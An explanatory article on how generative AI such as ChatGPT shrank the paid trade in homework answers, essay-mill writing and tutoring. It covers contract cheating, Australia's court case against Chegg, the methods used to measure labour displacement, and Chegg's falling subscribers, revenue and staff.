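# How Generative AI Displaced Paid Homework Help, Essay Writing and Tutoring

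## Paid answers, essays and tutoring before ChatGPT

Paid academic help consists of answers, written work or teaching that students buy from people outside their school or university. By 2022 the trade had three main branches. Homework-help platforms sold monthly subscriptions to worked solutions, essay mills sold custom-written papers, and tutors charged for their time. People did the work in all three, and many were freelancers in India and Kenya whose customers studied in the United States, Britain or Australia.

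In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a generative AI program that produces text, code and worked solutions on request. Within about three years, much of the paid trade in homework answers, essays and tutoring had shrunk. It is one of the earliest cases in which researchers can track AI replacing human work through subscriber counts, revenues and freelance orders. AI's effect is hard to isolate, because the trade had just come through a pandemic boom and governments had begun to outlaw parts of it before ChatGPT existed. Any estimate of that effect therefore has to start from the trade as it stood before the release.

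### From the student to the worker

Chegg, an American company that began by renting out textbooks, ran the leading homework-help platform. A subscription cost about $15 a month in the United States in 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *Chegg*. In Australia, the price was between about A$14.29 and A$28.55, depending on the product, according to Lenehan's (2026) Federal Court judgment in *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc*. Subscribers got access to an archive of existing answers and could post new questions, up to 20 a month when Lancaster and Cotarlan (2021) examined the site in *Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website*.

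New questions went to freelance "experts" whom Chegg engaged through its Indian subsidiary. If a 2020 blog guide for applicants, *how to earn money on chegg in free time*, is right, an expert had ten minutes to take or skip a question and then about two hours to answer it. Lancaster and Cotarlan found that about 90% of the 8,276 questions students posted in five science and engineering subjects on 1 March 2019 received at least one answer.

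Experts earned a fee per answer. A Chegg recruitment notice advertised an average income of 30,000 to 80,000 rupees a month. A pseudonymous post from about 2021, *Online part time job for degree pursuing and Graduates*, gave the rate for a computer science answer as 189 rupees, roughly $2.50. This is thin evidence for a pay scale, but taken at face value, it means an expert had to write about 160 answers a month to reach the bottom of the advertised range.

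Chegg kept the subscription fee, paid the expert, and owned the answer from then on, rather than taking an ordinary commission. At $2.50 an answer, a $15 subscription would have covered about six new solutions, but a subscriber could request 20. Chegg presumably made up the difference with its archive, because it could show an answer it had paid for once to every later subscriber with the same problem.

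Custom essays involved more middlemen. The student posted a job on an essay mill's website, which displayed profiles of apparently Western academics. BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* reported from Nairobi that the pictures tended to be fake and the writer was often a Kenyan student or graduate. Writers needed an account on the site to receive orders, and accounts with good reviews sold for as much as 500,000 shillings, about $4,550. Account owners then passed orders on to people who could not afford an account.

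CBS News' *As online education grows, the business of cheating is booming* reported that American students paid $20 to $50 a page. Account owners typically kept 75%, and the subcontracted writer could get as little as $5. The BBC reported lower pay for writers. Websites took up to half the fee, and a student writer named David earned 250 shillings a page, about $2.28. The two accounts are compatible. If a student pays $20 for a page, the site keeps half, and the account owner keeps 75% of the rest, the writer gets $2.50, close to what David earned.

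*How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education* (Newton, 2018), a review of the research, describes turnaround as fast. David could write 15 pages a day, so a writer like him needed a day or less to write an ordinary term paper.

Tutoring by the session was a more direct arrangement, in which the student booked a tutor, or connected to one on demand, and paid for the time. On marketplaces such as Wyzant and Preply, tutors set their own hourly rates and the platform kept a percentage, so prices varied widely. Chegg also sold live tutoring for a time. According to Gigworker, a guide for freelancers, it paid tutors $20 an hour with a five-minute minimum, so a tutor who answered a question in one minute still earned about $1.67. Demand was highest in the afternoons and evenings, and the guide recommended the work as a second job. An expert on the question board would have had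 to write eight computer science answers in an hour to earn as much. Chegg could, however, sell a written answer repeatedly, which it could not do with an hour of tutoring.

### Where help becomes contract cheating

Contract cheating means submitting assessed work that a third party completed, usually for payment, as one's own. Robert Clarke and Thomas Lancaster introduced the term in 2006, in a study of students who invited bids for their computing assignments on a freelance website. The definition depends on what the student does with the work, so it is awkward to apply to a business that sells the same page to students revising for a test and students copying out an assignment.

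Under this definition, a student who copies a stored solution to a textbook exercise is contract cheating if the lecturer set the exercise for marks, even if an expert wrote the solution months earlier for somebody else. Paying for the same solution to a practice exercise is not contract cheating, because nobody submits anything. Lancaster and Cotarlan point out that contract cheating sellers traditionally sold each piece of work to a single student, while sites like Chegg could sell one answer to many. The seller's guilt is harder to establish than the student's, since a textbook question doesn't show whether it counts towards a grade.

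An answer that arrives during an exam is much harder to defend as study help, because the work is assessed and timed, and the student has no plausible use for the answer except to hand it in.

A tutor who explains why a paragraph fails is teaching, but rewriting it for the student may not count as teaching. Newton quotes a definition that he wrote with the legal scholar Michael Draper, under which a third party "completes" an assessment when its contribution leaves "reasonable doubt as to whose work the assessment represents". By that test, a tutor could correct a student's spelling but not supply a new argument. Two honest markers could disagree about heavy editing, which falls between the two, and this limits how exact any count of contract cheating can be. Whether the student paid does not settle the matter, because students may pay tutors for legitimate teaching and some researchers count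 unpaid work by friends and relatives as contract cheating.

### The Australian case against Chegg

Australia made it unlawful in 2020 to provide an academic cheating service. The law applies to providers and leaves universities to discipline students. It covers anyone who provides work to students, or does work for them, if that work is, or "could reasonably be regarded" as, a substantial part of an assessment task that the students must do themselves. England banned essay mills in 2022. In the United States, 17 states had laws against contract cheating, but CBS found that they were rarely enforced.

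In October 2024 the regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), brought the first case under the law, alleging that Chegg had breached it five times in 2021 and 2022. Information Age's *Australian govt sues study help website* reported that Chegg denied helping the students to cheat. Chegg had started its own court action against TEQSA less than a month before TEQSA brought its case, according to Times Higher Education's *Chegg accused of breaching Australia’s anti-cheating law* (2024).

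Chegg's terms of use forbade students to submit its material as their own, and the site reminded subscribers of its "Honor Code" every time they posted a question. The company trained its experts to look out for words such as "exam", "test" and "quiz", and told them not to answer exam questions. Lancaster and Cotarlan judged this system a failure in 2021. They saw questions with marks printed beside them and cases where one user had posted several questions in quick succession. They found no sign that anyone approved requests before they went live or held them back while an exam was running.

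Chegg settled before the hearing and admitted three breaches, all involving students at Monash University in Melbourne. On 27 March 2026 the court ordered it to pay a A$500,000 penalty and A$150,000 in costs.

In the clearest case, a student uploaded screenshots of a databases exam on 1 November 2021, an expert answered the same day, and the student submitted the answer. In another, an engineering student posted an assignment on water flow, received a handwritten solution within about a day, and later submitted work with the same errors. The student told Monash, "I relied on Chegg to complete this assignment".

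Lenehan proceeded on the basis that a different subscriber had posted the programming assignment, and that the student who submitted the answer had merely found it on the site. This made no legal difference, because the statute does not require proof that the provider served a particular student. The judge also held that "work" in the statute means the intellectual labour of producing an answer, not just the finished product. Together, these points mean that the law covers much of the archive, at least where the question was recognisably an assessment. Both programming tasks had marks printed on them. The judgment does not decide whether the law also covers a bare textbook exercise, which would have no marks.

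The court partly accepted Chegg's position. It agreed that there was no evidence that the breaches were deliberate or that senior managers knew of them, and it set the penalty at less than a third of the A$1,665,000 maximum. It also took into account that Chegg's revenue had since fallen. But Chegg had not reported the breaches itself, and the judge doubted that its strengthened safeguards would work. TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws* called the result a clear signal to such services. The case is a weaker precedent than a contested trial would have been, because the court relied on facts that the two sides had agreed, and three admitted breaches do not show what share of Chegg's traffic was cheating. The law may still change. In November 2026 the Australian government introduced a bill on the regulator's powers and penalties, which Norton (2026), in *TEQSA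 reform legislation*, summarises as wider powers and higher fines.

### How many students paid

The usual baseline for paid cheating is Newton's review, which pooled 71 survey samples from 65 studies going back to 1978, with 54,514 participants. On average, 3.52% of students admitted paying someone to do their work. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%.

The jump may be smaller than it looks. Newton found a significant upward trend over the years, but noted that students had become more willing to report cheating of every kind, so the rise may not be specific to paid work. The survey questions also differed, and some covered papers that students had "purchased or obtained", which includes free essays from friends.

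Self-reports are weak evidence here because students have to admit to something that could lose them their degree. Many of the surveys did not guarantee anonymity. Many also recruited whichever students were easy to reach and got few replies, and students who had cheated had good reason not to respond. Newton concluded that the designs probably led to under-reporting. Better measures were scarce. Essay mills advertised their products as free of plagiarism, meaning that software that looks for copied text would not detect them. Experiments that give students a chance to cheat and count how many do had become rare, possibly for ethical reasons.

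The review is a limited baseline for what came later. It recorded only whether students had ever paid, so it cannot be used to estimate how many orders they placed or how much they spent. It excluded payment for exams, the use of Chegg that troubled universities most. A student with a $15 subscription might also have honestly answered "no" when asked about paying someone to write an assignment.

### The pandemic surge

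When universities moved their teaching and exams online in the spring of 2020, students began posting many more questions on Chegg. Lancaster and Cotarlan counted the questions posted in computer science, physics, chemistry, mechanical engineering and electrical engineering over two academic years. From September to March, the daily average was about 13% higher in the second year than in the first. From April to August, it was 196% higher, up from 6,759 questions a day in 2019 to 20,025 in 2020.

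Comparing the same months controls for the academic calendar, so the timing is hard to explain without the move online. It is less certain that the extra questions were cheating. Students cut off from classrooms and study groups also had honest reasons to look for help, and Lancaster and Cotarlan could not trace questions to particular courses. Still, many of the questions showed the marks available or the randomised numbers typical of online exams. *Cheating and Chegg*, a 2021 retrospective on an engineering course of more than 200 students, also describes a rising rate of cheating as assessments moved online.

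By March 2021 Chegg's shares had risen 345% since the first American lockdown, and the company was worth more than $12 billion. At the end of June it had 4.9 million subscribers, 31% more than a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rampant online cheating is the dark side of remote learning* (2021).

Chegg's revenue peaked in 2021 at $776.3 million, up 20%, but its *Q4 21 Press Release* shows that growth had slowed by the last quarter, when revenue rose 1% and subscribers 5%. The *Q3 22 Earnings Release*, the last set of quarterly results before ChatGPT, reports a 4% fall in revenue from a year earlier, caused by a drop in textbook sales from roughly $25 million to about $5 million. Revenue from Chegg's online services rose 8% in the same quarter, and subscribers rose 9% to 4.8 million.

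Chegg's total revenue peaked in 2021, but its subscriber count peaked in 2022, at 8.2 million over the whole year (the Australian judgment gives 8.1 million). This annual figure is larger than any quarterly count because students come and go between terms. Subscription revenue also grew in 2022, by 9% to $672 million. That year is the better starting point for measuring the decline of the homework-help business, since a fall measured from total revenue in 2021 would include the loss of textbook sales. Growth had slowed sharply from its pandemic pace by 2022, but annual subscriber numbers had not yet fallen after the return to classrooms.

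## What displacement means and how its speed is calculated

Displacement is the loss of paid human work that results when buyers use AI instead of human-made answers they would otherwise have bought. A company's sales figures measure it only indirectly. Chegg can lose a subscriber without its experts losing any work, because the subscriber may only have read old answers from the archive. It can also keep a customer but stop paying a person to answer that customer's questions.

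Discussions of displacement often confuse five quantities: students' use of AI, sellers' lost sales, the fall in what people produce, the fall in what they earn, and the number of jobs lost. These can change by very different amounts in the same market.

### From AI use to lost jobs

AI use is the easiest of these to measure and the weakest evidence of displacement. In a poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, 2026). The most common use was to have a concept explained (61%), while 12% had put AI-generated text directly into their work. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a concept might otherwise have asked a friend, reread the textbook or given up. In Newton's recent samples, 15.7% of students had paid for work. Even if the true share were twice that, most of the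 94% cannot have been essay-mill customers.

Lost sales are the fall in what students buy, whether subscriptions, essays or hours of tutoring. Lost human output is the fall in the answers, pages or hours that people produce. The two are nearly the same for a tutor paid by the hour, but only loosely connected on a homework-help platform with a large archive.

Lost earnings depend on pay rates as well as output. Writers can earn less even when their output does not fall, if a platform cuts its rates because writers have fewer other places to work.

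Lost jobs are the hardest to observe in this trade, because official US figures could stay flat even if the whole essay trade disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 7.4 million people in the United States who lost or left jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. The count covers only wage and salary workers, so it leaves out all self-employed people, including an American freelance tutor who loses bookings. It also leaves out a Kenyan essay writer, because the survey covers only the United States.

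### An invented service

Suppose a service sells 10,000 answers a month, all newly written by people. It pays its writers $2 an answer, or $20,000 a month. Over the next 24 months, students turn to AI and sales fall to 4,000 answers a month. Assume for now that nothing else in the market changes, so AI accounts for every lost sale.

The firm then uses AI to produce half of the answers it still sells, and people write the other 2,000. With fewer orders available to writers, the firm also cuts their pay by a quarter, to $1.50 an answer, so they earn $3,000 in total.

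| Monthly quantity | Before | After 24 months | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sold | 10,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Answers written by people | 10,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Writers' total earnings | $20,000 | $3,000 | 85% |

Sales are 40% of what they were, the writers keep half of the work on those sales, and they are paid three-quarters of the old rate. Multiplied together, these leave the writers with 15% of their former income. An analyst who had only the sales figure and assumed that earnings fell in proportion would expect the writers to be sharing $8,000.

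Students' choices accounted for 6,000 of the 8,000 lost human answers, and the firm's choice accounted for the other 2,000. Both count as substitution because the firm also bought human answers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models decisions like the firm's, in which an organisation assigns a task to a person or an AI agent based on cost and risk. It separates that decision from technological exposure (whether AI could do the task) and from the eventual effect on the labour market. A firm might keep its writers long after AI could produce the answers, for instance if correcting the AI's mistakes cost more than $2 an answer.

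The fall in total earnings doesn't determine how many jobs are lost. Suppose the service began with 100 writers, each producing 100 answers a month and earning $200. It could keep 20 writers at 100 answers each, pay them $150 each, and drop the other 80. It could also keep all 100 writers, give each of them 20 answers, and pay them $30 each. Total earnings fall by 85% in both cases, but the number of people still working falls by 80% in the first and doesn't change in the second. Freelance platforms can easily end up closer to the second case, because keeping an idle writer registered costs them very little.

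Now suppose students get 21,000 answers a month from AI, and 6,000 of these replace a purchase. The other 15,000 are market expansion, meaning AI use by people who would not have bought the human service. On average, each AI answer displaces about 0.29 of a sale. Counting all 21,000 as lost sales would put the loss at more than twice the number of answers the service ever sold.

Economists met the same problem when students began downloading music without paying. *Piracy on the High C's* (Rob and Waldfogel, 2004) surveyed 412 American college and master's students about their downloads and purchases, and estimated that each downloaded album reduced purchases by about 0.2 albums, though possibly by much more. On average, the students valued the albums they downloaded a third to a half less than the ones they bought, which helps explain why so many downloads did not replace a purchase. Free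 homework answers probably also attract low-value use, but the music estimate cannot be applied to homework, because a deadline may make one answer worth a great deal.

The split also depends on what counts as an answer. If a student needs three chatbot answers to replace one from an expert, the 6,000 lost purchases account for 18,000 AI answers. Market expansion then shrinks to 3,000 answers, although the writers still lose 6,000 purchases.

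### New work that could offset the loss

The invented service has so far only taken work away from people. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks divided between labour and capital. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. It can also raise productivity, and cheaper production may increase demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks in which people have an advantage counteract displacement through what the economists call the reinstatement effect.

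An expert on a homework-help platform reads the question, solves it, writes out the steps and checks them. If AI takes over the solving and writing, the firm may still pay people to check. At 50 cents a check, reviewing the 2,000 automated answers would add $1,000 to the writers' income and reduce their loss from 85% to 80%. To bring their income back to the original $20,000, they would need 34,000 checks a month, 17 times the number of AI answers the firm sells. Low prices could in principle attract enough new customers, but this seems unlikely when students can get answers directly from a chatbot.

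The offset may also go to people other than those who lost work. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these effects from industry-level data, and a new job reviewing AI output in California would count towards the recovery of American labour demand but wouldn't help an expert in India who lost orders. The recovery isn't automatic either. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their article to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

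### Half-life

Percentage falls are hard to compare when they cover different lengths of time. A 60% fall over one year is much faster than a 60% fall over four. The half-life puts them on the same scale, as the time a quantity takes to fall by half at its current rate of decline:

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(Q0/Qt)

Q0 is the starting quantity, Qt is the quantity after time t, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes exponential decline, meaning the quantity loses the same fraction of what remains in each period. If the rate is k, then Qt = Q0 × e^(−kt), so k = ln(Q0/Qt)/t. The quantity halves when kt reaches ln 2, or about 0.693.

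The half-life of the invented service's sales is 24 × 0.693 / ln(10,000/4,000), or about 18 months. It is about 10 months for human output and about 9 for earnings. A claim that AI halved "the business" in a certain time is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies sales, human output or earnings.

The formula uses only two observations, so it doesn't reflect how sales changed between them. If the service's sales had held steady for six months after ChatGPT appeared and then fallen to 4,000 over the next 18, the half-life during the decline would have been under 14 months. If the first observation were a temporary peak, some of the measured fall would be a return to normal.

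A constant rate is an especially poor assumption when adoption is uneven. Stephenson and Armstrong report that the share of British undergraduates using AI in at least one way rose from 66% in their institute's 2024 survey to 92% in 2025, then to only 95% in 2026. If students cancel subscriptions when they first take up AI, losses should be heaviest between the 2024 and 2025 surveys and slow afterwards. But losses might also continue for years if existing users come to trust AI with more of their work or the models improve.

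Some buyers may never switch. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly sales go to students who insist on a human answer. Sales to everyone else have then fallen from 7,000 to 1,000, a half-life of less than nine months. The simple formula predicts that total sales will drop from 4,000 to 1,600 over the following 24 months, but with the loyal group included, they drop only to a little over 3,100. Both models fit the two data points from the first two years exactly, so more data is needed to tell which is right.

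The two observations should also come from the same point in the academic year, because use of homework services drops sharply between November and July every year, even when nothing is displacing them.

### The sales that would have happened anyway

A half-life measures the speed of a decline but doesn't identify its cause. To work out how much of the decline AI caused, an analyst needs to know what would have happened to the same service without generative AI. Nobody can observe this counterfactual.

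Researchers often estimate displacement with difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design. The method subtracts the change in a less affected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. The less affected group's change serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the affected group anyway.

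Suppose another company sells live language lessons to the invented homework service's students. Over the same two years, its bookings fell by 10%, from 5,000 to 4,500 a month, for reasons unrelated to AI. If homework sales would also have fallen by 10% without AI, they would have dropped to 9,000 a month. They actually dropped to 4,000, so AI accounts for 5,000 of the lost monthly sales, and the other 1,000 would have been lost anyway. The estimate of AI answers that replaced a purchase therefore falls from 6,000 to 5,000, and the estimate of market expansion rises to 16,000.

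This depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the treatment, the average outcomes of the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*). The method also assumes that the treatment had no effect before it began, which is easy to accept here because few students could have cancelled a subscription in anticipation of ChatGPT.

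"The same amount" could mean the same percentage, as the example assumed, or the same number of sales. In the second case, the homework service would have dropped by 500 to 9,500 without AI, and AI's effect would be 5,500. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the assumption holds on every such scale only under quite restrictive conditions. Percentages seem more natural for two services of different sizes, but the analyst has to defend that choice.

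### When the comparison goes wrong

Sales of the two services might have followed different trends even without AI. Online exams gave the homework service a pandemic boom that language lessons may not have shared. If homework sales would have fallen by 25% anyway as students returned to campus, the true counterfactual is 7,500 and AI's effect is 3,500. The calculation above would then overstate AI's effect by 1,500 sales, which were lost because the boom ended.

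Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found a real case of such drift. They compared monthly posts in question-and-answer communities on the discussion site Reddit with posts in 90 hobby communities, using the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Posts in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). An earlier trend accounted for the whole drop, which might otherwise look like strong evidence that people had taken their questions to ChatGPT. When Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis at 66 placebo launch dates before ChatGPT existed, they found that the curiosity communities had already been shrinking by roughly 18% a year relative to the hobby communities. They found no decline in communities that give practical advice, such as legal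 or financial help.

Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the treatment, but Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often have too little statistical power to detect a difference in trends. They discuss a more cautious approach, which is to assume that the groups could have drifted apart after the treatment by as much as they ever did before it, and then check whether the estimated effect still holds.

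If customers of the comparison service also use AI, the estimate can be wrong even when the two services would have followed parallel paths without it. Some language students may have started practising conversation with a chatbot, so the language service's actual bookings are no longer a measure of what would have happened without AI. If AI caused half of the 10% fall in those bookings, they would have fallen by only 5% without it. The homework service would then have had 9,500 sales without AI, so the true effect is 5,500 lost sales, but difference-in-differences still gives 5,000. If AI took 60% of sales from both services, the estimated effect would be zero.

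*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) derives the direction of this error for policies whose effects cross geographic boundaries. A spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction. So if AI harms the comparison group, the estimated harm to the affected group is too small, and if AI helps the comparison group, perhaps because students spend the money they saved on Chegg on language lessons, it is too large.

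Some researchers respond by making narrower claims. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (Safari and Babaei, 2026) compares articles by researchers in mainly English-speaking countries with articles from elsewhere. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so Safari and Babaei describe their result as a difference in how the groups changed after 2022, not as the effect of AI. Similarly, an analyst who compared two homework subjects, one easier for ChatGPT than the other, could measure how much more one subject lost to AI, but not any loss common to both.

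The alternative is to find a comparison group that AI barely touched. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a trade-off in which excluding more possible comparisons removes contaminated ones but leaves less data. The trade-off is severe in the market for academic help. Piano lessons are a cleaner comparison than language lessons, but they have no exam season and got no boost from online tests, so there is less reason to expect that their sales and those of homework help would have followed the same path without AI.

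An analyst can also forecast the service's sales from its own past, without a comparison group. For Chegg, the result would depend heavily on which period the analyst projected forward. Subscriber growth slowed sharply between mid-2021 and the release of ChatGPT. An analyst who used the earlier growth rate would count millions of subscribers as lost to AI when Chegg probably would never have gained them.

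## How fast Chegg lost subscribers and revenue

Chegg lost subscribers slowly at first, then faster. It had 5.3 million from April to June 2022, the last spring before ChatGPT. It had 4.4 million in the same months of 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025.

The table gives Chegg's quarterly results for the spring and summer of each year. Revenue is in millions of dollars.

| Year | Subscribers, April–June | Revenue, April–June | Revenue, July–September |
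|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.9 million | 198.5 | 171.9 |
| 2022 | 5.3 million | 194.7 | 164.7 |
| 2023 | 4.8 million | 182.9 | 157.9 |
| 2024 | 4.4 million | 163.1 | 136.6 |
| 2025 | 2.6 million | 105.1 | 77.7 |
| 2026 | not in the release | 51.8 | 46.5 |

Chegg's subscriber numbers fell by 8% or 9% in each of the first two years after spring 2022, and by about 40% in the third. At the average rate over all three years, they would halve in 35 months, but at the third year's rate they would halve in about 16. If they had fallen steadily at the average rate, Chegg would have had 3.3 million subscribers in spring 2024, about a million fewer than it did.

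From 2021 to 2024, Chegg's summer revenue was 13% to 16% below its spring revenue every year. However, its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to American regulators, describes the business as generally free of significant seasonal fluctuations.

Chegg's subscription revenue fell mostly because it lost subscribers, not because prices fell. In the last quarter of 2024, it earned $128.5 million from subscriptions, 23% less than a year earlier, while subscriber numbers fell by 21% to 3.6 million (Chegg, 2025). Revenue per subscriber therefore dropped by only 2% or 3%.

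### Where the published figures break off

The subscriber count for spring 2025 is the last in the series. In its next earnings release, Chegg (2025) blamed lower revenue on reduced traffic and fewer subscribers but gave no count. The spring 2026 release also had no count, although Chegg (2026) described monthly retention in its main homework product as very strong.

A service can lose subscribers quickly even when its retention is strong. Suppose it has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 10% leave each month, and 100 new ones join. If sign-ups halve to 50 a month, the service has about 770 subscribers after six months and 640 after a year, and eventually settles at 500, even though it still retains 90% of its subscribers each month. Chegg is vulnerable to this because students graduate, so it has to keep finding new ones. Subscriber counts also lag behind a fall in sign-ups, so some of a year's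 losses may come from students who didn't join the year before.

Chegg also changed its revenue categories. Until late 2025, it divided its sales into "Subscription Services" and "Skills and Other". The first category combined the homework subscriptions with Busuu, a language-learning app that Chegg bought in 2022. The second combined job-skills courses with advertising, content licensing and textbooks. Chegg now groups Busuu and the job-skills courses as "Chegg Skilling" and everything else as "Academic Services".

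The new categories measure the homework business better because they exclude Busuu, the language app. Subscription revenue grew 9% in 2022, the baseline year, but some of that growth came from buying Busuu, so homework help grew more slowly.

Chegg's *Segment Information* (2026) applies the new categories back to 2023. Academic Services revenue fell from $639.5 million that year to $543.6 million in 2024 and $308.3 million in 2025. Skilling revenue fell from $76.8 million to $74.0 million and then $68.7 million over the same years. There is no matching figure for 2022, and that year's $672 million of subscription revenue is not directly comparable with the later Academic Services figures because the two are defined differently.

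Chegg's Academic Services segment still includes more than homework subscriptions. Its revenue fell by $235.4 million in 2025, and Chegg attributed $223.8 million of the decline to subscriptions and most of the rest to advertising. Licensing Chegg's content added $10.8 million but brought its experts no new questions to answer. Without this revenue, the segment would have shrunk by 45% instead of 43%.

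Chegg's total revenue fell by 13% in the United States and 20% elsewhere in 2024, then by 40% and 29% in 2025. The larger foreign drop in 2024 does not show that foreign students left Chegg first, because the totals include Busuu, a language app with many users outside the United States. According to Chegg's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Busuu switched that year to a model in which basic use is free. That could have reduced foreign revenue even if homework subscriptions had not fallen.

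### The share price in May 2023

On 1 May 2023, Chegg reported its first-quarter results. Dan Rosensweig, the chief executive, said that student interest in ChatGPT had risen sharply since March and that Chegg now believed ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. The next day the shares fell by about 48%, from $17.60 to $9.08, cutting Chegg's market value by roughly $1 billion.

In the first quarter of 2023, Chegg's revenue was down 7% from a year earlier and its number of subscribers was down 5%, to 5.1 million. Revenue was down 6% in the second quarter, 4% in the third and 8% in the fourth, each compared with the same quarter of 2022. Over the twelve months from April 2023, Chegg's revenue was about $703 million, 6.5% less than in the previous twelve months.

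A share price can fall much faster than sales because it reflects the profits that investors expect in all future years. Suppose a company earns $100 a year and investors expect it to do so forever. If they want a return of 10% a year, they will pay $100/0.10, or $1,000, for the company. Now suppose they learn that next year's profit will still be $100, but that profits will shrink by 9% a year after that. The company is then worth $100/(0.10 + 0.09), or about $526, which is 47% less, even though its profit hasn't fallen yet.

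The fall in Chegg's share price on 2 May 2023 therefore reflects losses that investors expected, and is little evidence of how much work people had already lost. It also doesn't show when investors expected the losses to come, because the same price could have reflected a slow decline they thought certain or a sudden collapse they thought fairly unlikely.

Chegg's revenue took more than two years to fall by the percentage its shares had lost in one day in May 2023. Compared with the same quarters of 2022, revenue was down 46% in spring 2025 and 53% that summer. By then the shares were far below $9.08, which suggests that investors in May 2023 had, if anything, been too optimistic. On 3 November 2026 the shares were at $0.68 and the company was worth $74.4 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026).

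Chegg's share price is also a poor guide to how much of its value ChatGPT destroyed. The 48% fall after the warning removed $1 billion, which implies that the company was worth about $2.1 billion just before it. Chegg had been worth more than $12 billion in March 2021, so it had lost more than four-fifths of that value before it reported any effect from ChatGPT.

Chegg's reported losses are also a poor measure of how fast its business shrank. The company lost $837.1 million in 2024 and only $103.4 million in 2025, even though revenue fell by 14% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Most of the 2024 loss was a $677.2 million impairment charge, which a company records when it decides its assets will earn less than it had assumed. Like the fall in the share price, the charge reflects expected future losses all at once.

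### Five rounds of layoffs

Chegg cut about 80 jobs in June 2023, a month after the warning. Much larger cuts followed in 2024 and 2025. Dividing the number of job cuts in each announcement by their share of the workforce gives a rough count of staff before the cuts.

| Announced | Jobs cut | Share of workforce | Approximate staff before the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | about 80 | 4% | 2,000 |
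| June 2024 | 441 | 23% | 1,900 |
| November 2024 | 319 | 21% | 1,500 |
| May 2025 | 248 | 22% | 1,100 |
| October 2025 | 388 | 45% | 860 |

Chegg cut 1,396 jobs in four rounds of layoffs in 2024 and 2025. It puts the two 2025 rounds at about 640 jobs, or 56% of its workforce. The table's percentages for those rounds, 22% and 45%, add up to more than 56% because the October cut was 45% of a workforce that had already shrunk. Keeping 78% of the staff and then 55% of those leaves 43%, close to the 44% that Chegg's total implies.

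Chegg had 595 employees at the end of 2025, 411 of them outside the United States. That is more than the 470 or so left after subtracting the October layoffs from the previous headcount. Some of the laid-off employees were probably still on the payroll, since Chegg expected to pay severance over two quarters and was still paying it in 2026.

Chegg's workforce shrank faster than its revenue in 2025. The company linked the job cuts to competition and to students' use of generative AI, but they were also part of a plan to reduce costs (excluding some items, such as share-based pay) from $536 million in 2024 to under $250 million by 2026. Managers who expect sales to keep falling have reason to cut more jobs than last year's sales require. Closing the American offices and moving towards selling training to employers would have changed the workforce even if sales had held steady.

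Most of the savings came from spending less on people who did not produce answers. In 2025, employee costs fell by $65.4 million in research and development and by $50.9 million in general and administrative work, partly because Chegg granted less pay in shares. Employee costs for producing and delivering its services fell by only $4.6 million. The employee series also excludes the freelance experts. Many of the 388 jobs that Chegg cut in October 2025 belonged to people who built, sold or managed the service.

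### The half-life of Academic Services

In the third quarter of 2026, Chegg's total revenue was $46.5 million, 40% less than a year earlier. Academic Services revenue fell from $60.159 million to $30.026 million, while Skilling revenue fell from $17.583 million to $16.442 million (EconoTimes, *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million*, 2026).

For Academic Services, the half-life is

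12 × ln 2 / ln(60.159/30.026) ≈ 12.0 months.

The same calculation gives a halving time of about 16 months for total revenue and more than ten years for Skilling. Using total revenue would overstate the halving time of Chegg's homework business by a third.

The total is misleading because it combines two businesses that shrank at very different rates. Academic Services supplied 77% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and fell by 50%, accounting for nearly all of the overall decline. Skilling supplied the other 23% and fell by only 6%.

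This distortion grows as the homework business shrinks. Skilling was 12% of Chegg's revenue in 2024 and 35% in the third quarter of 2026. If Academic Services halved again over the following year, to $15 million, and Skilling stayed at $16.4 million, total revenue would fall by 32%. If the same thing happened the year after, total revenue would fall by 24%. Chegg could therefore report a slowing decline while its homework revenue kept halving every year.

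The rate of decline in Academic Services has changed. Chegg (2026) reported segment figures for the first quarter, and the second-quarter figures can be estimated from its total revenue and Skilling revenue.

| Comparison | Academic Services revenue | Fall | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | $639.5m to $543.6m | 15% | 51 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | $543.6m to $308.3m | 43% | 15 months |
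| First quarter, 2025 to 2026 | $105.3m to $45.7m | 57% | 10 months |
| Second quarter, 2025 to 2026 | about $88m to $34m | 61% | 9 months |
| Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | $60.2m to $30.0m | 50% | 12 months |

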